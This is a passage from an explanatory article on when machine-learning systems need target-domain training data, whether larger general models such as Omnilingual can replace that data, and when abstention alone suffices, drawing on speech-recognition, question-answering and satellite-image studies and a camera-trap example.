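| One speaker | 16 minutes | 75.9% | 85.4% | 97.6% |
| One speaker | 102 minutes | 79.4% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Many speakers | 16 minutes | 53.2% | 62.2% | 79.8% |
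| Many speakers | 102 minutes | 34.9% | 37.9% | 59.3% |

Sixteen minutes of speech from many speakers was more useful than 102 minutes from one. Bartley and Ragni conclude that variety mattered most and quantity least. However, their many-speaker recordings also included the same three kinds of speech as the tests, while the single speaker was reading literature, so the results don't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of a close match. Quantity also mattered a lot once the data were varied, since adding more data cut the error rate by 18 to 24 percentage points.

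Training data can closely match the target domain without coming from the target dataset. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, 2,000 questions from SearchQA raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 48.4% to 56.6%, while 2,000 questions from TriviaQA itself raised it only to 50.5%. Both datasets use passages from the web, and the passages' writing style may have mattered more than which dataset the questions came from.

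A thousand photographs from one camera on one clear morning would therefore be a poor sample of the second reserve. The ecologists should label photographs from a range of cameras, seasons, times of day and weather conditions.

### Could a larger general model replace domain data?

A sufficiently broad model might already know the new domain and need no data from it. The strongest current language models lend this objection some support, since they answer most of the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience correctly without any training by the user. The evidence from speech recognition is more mixed.

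Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues (2026), in *BuzzASR*, fine-tuned Whisper separately for 102 languages, using at most 100 hours of speech for each. They measured the share of wrong characters rather than wrong words, because word length varies so much between languages. The median error rate fell from 15.5% to 7.6%, and the fine-tuned models beat the original on 77 languages. The gains were largest where Whisper had been weakest. Fine-tuning helped little or not at all for many widely used languages, such as English and French, and it made results substantially worse for Finnish and Marathi.

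The same models beat Omnilingual 7B, a general speech model more than four times the size of Whisper, on only 42 of the 102 languages. They beat a version of Omnilingual closer to Whisper's size on 60. Both counts slightly overstate the models' performance, because they take the better of two fine-tuning methods for each language. A user who could run the larger model would usually have no reason to choose the specialised one.

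*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) found the opposite in recordings of spontaneous speech in African languages. The table gives word error rates averaged over 14 languages.

| Model | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Omnilingual, 300 million parameters | 39.2% |
| Omnilingual, 1 billion parameters | 33.9% |
| Omnilingual, 7 billion parameters | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.1% |
| Sahara-v2, tuned for the region | 23.8% |

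Larger versions of Omnilingual did better, but the improvement from one to seven billion parameters was small compared with Sahara's lead. Sahara had the lowest error rate on nine of the 14 languages, Gemini on three and the largest Omnilingual on two.

Awobade and colleagues work for the company that makes Sahara. They also used their best-performing model to flag suspect recordings, which could have favoured that model, although people listened to the recordings before removing any. An independent test would be more convincing.

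The solar-panel results are also evidence against relying on larger models. At high resolution, the largest YOLO11 network had 22 times as many parameters as the smallest but a lower average score after fine-tuning (0.390 against 0.444). At low resolution, all five sizes scored between 0.40 and 0.42. But Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi used the same training settings for every size, which may not have suited the largest network, and they didn't test a general model designed for satellite or aerial images.

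These results conflict less than they appear to, because a large general model may already have been trained on data from the target domain. Omnilingual was built to recognise more than 1,600 languages, so its success on a rare language doesn't show that training on speech in that language is unnecessary, since someone else may have collected that speech. Size seems to help most when the broad training data include something close to the target, and a user can find out whether they do only by testing the model on labelled target data.

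Fine-tuning can also combine a general model with domain data. Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues expect that fine-tuning Omnilingual would give better results than fine-tuning Whisper, though they didn't try it. Their models may do less well on other recordings, since the training and test recordings came from the same collections. When they trained on one collection and tested on another, performance fell slightly. None of these speech studies tested abstention, so they show how domain data can improve the best performance possible with abstention, but not how close a confidence score would come to it.

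### When abstention alone is enough

If the predictor is already fairly accurate on the target, the ecologists may not need to retrain it. The tumour classifier was right on 70% of slides from the new hospital, so there were many correct predictions for a good confidence score to select. Retraining may also be unnecessary when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If they make up 2% of all inputs, declining all of them lowers coverage by at most two percentage points.

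Abstention can also be enough when users, such as the chemists looking for leads, need only a few good answers. Similarly, Bartley and Ragni note that speech recognisers with word error rates of around 70% can still help people search recordings for keywords. The Cornish model must have got at least 27% of the words in the interview right, which might be enough to find a passage that mentions a topic several times.

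More labels wouldn't help much with photographs that are too blurred to tell one species from another. A sharper camera could make higher accuracy possible, but without one the system should abstain on these photographs.

Labelling training data may not be worthwhile for a small job. Suppose 2,000 labels would raise accuracy from 8% to 60%. With the ordinary score from the opening example, the system would then have 19% coverage at the 95% target. If the ecologists have only 5,000 photographs, it would answer about 580 of the remaining 3,000, far fewer than the 2,000 they labelled. With 100,000 photographs, it would answer about 19,000.

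If people labeled every photograph that the system declined, the ecologists would get training data from work they had to do anyway, and could retrain the classifier as the labels accumulated. But those labels would cover only declined photographs, so the ecologists couldn't use them to check whether the answers the system gave were right. Even a project that relies on abstention alone needs people to check a random sample of the answers the system gives.
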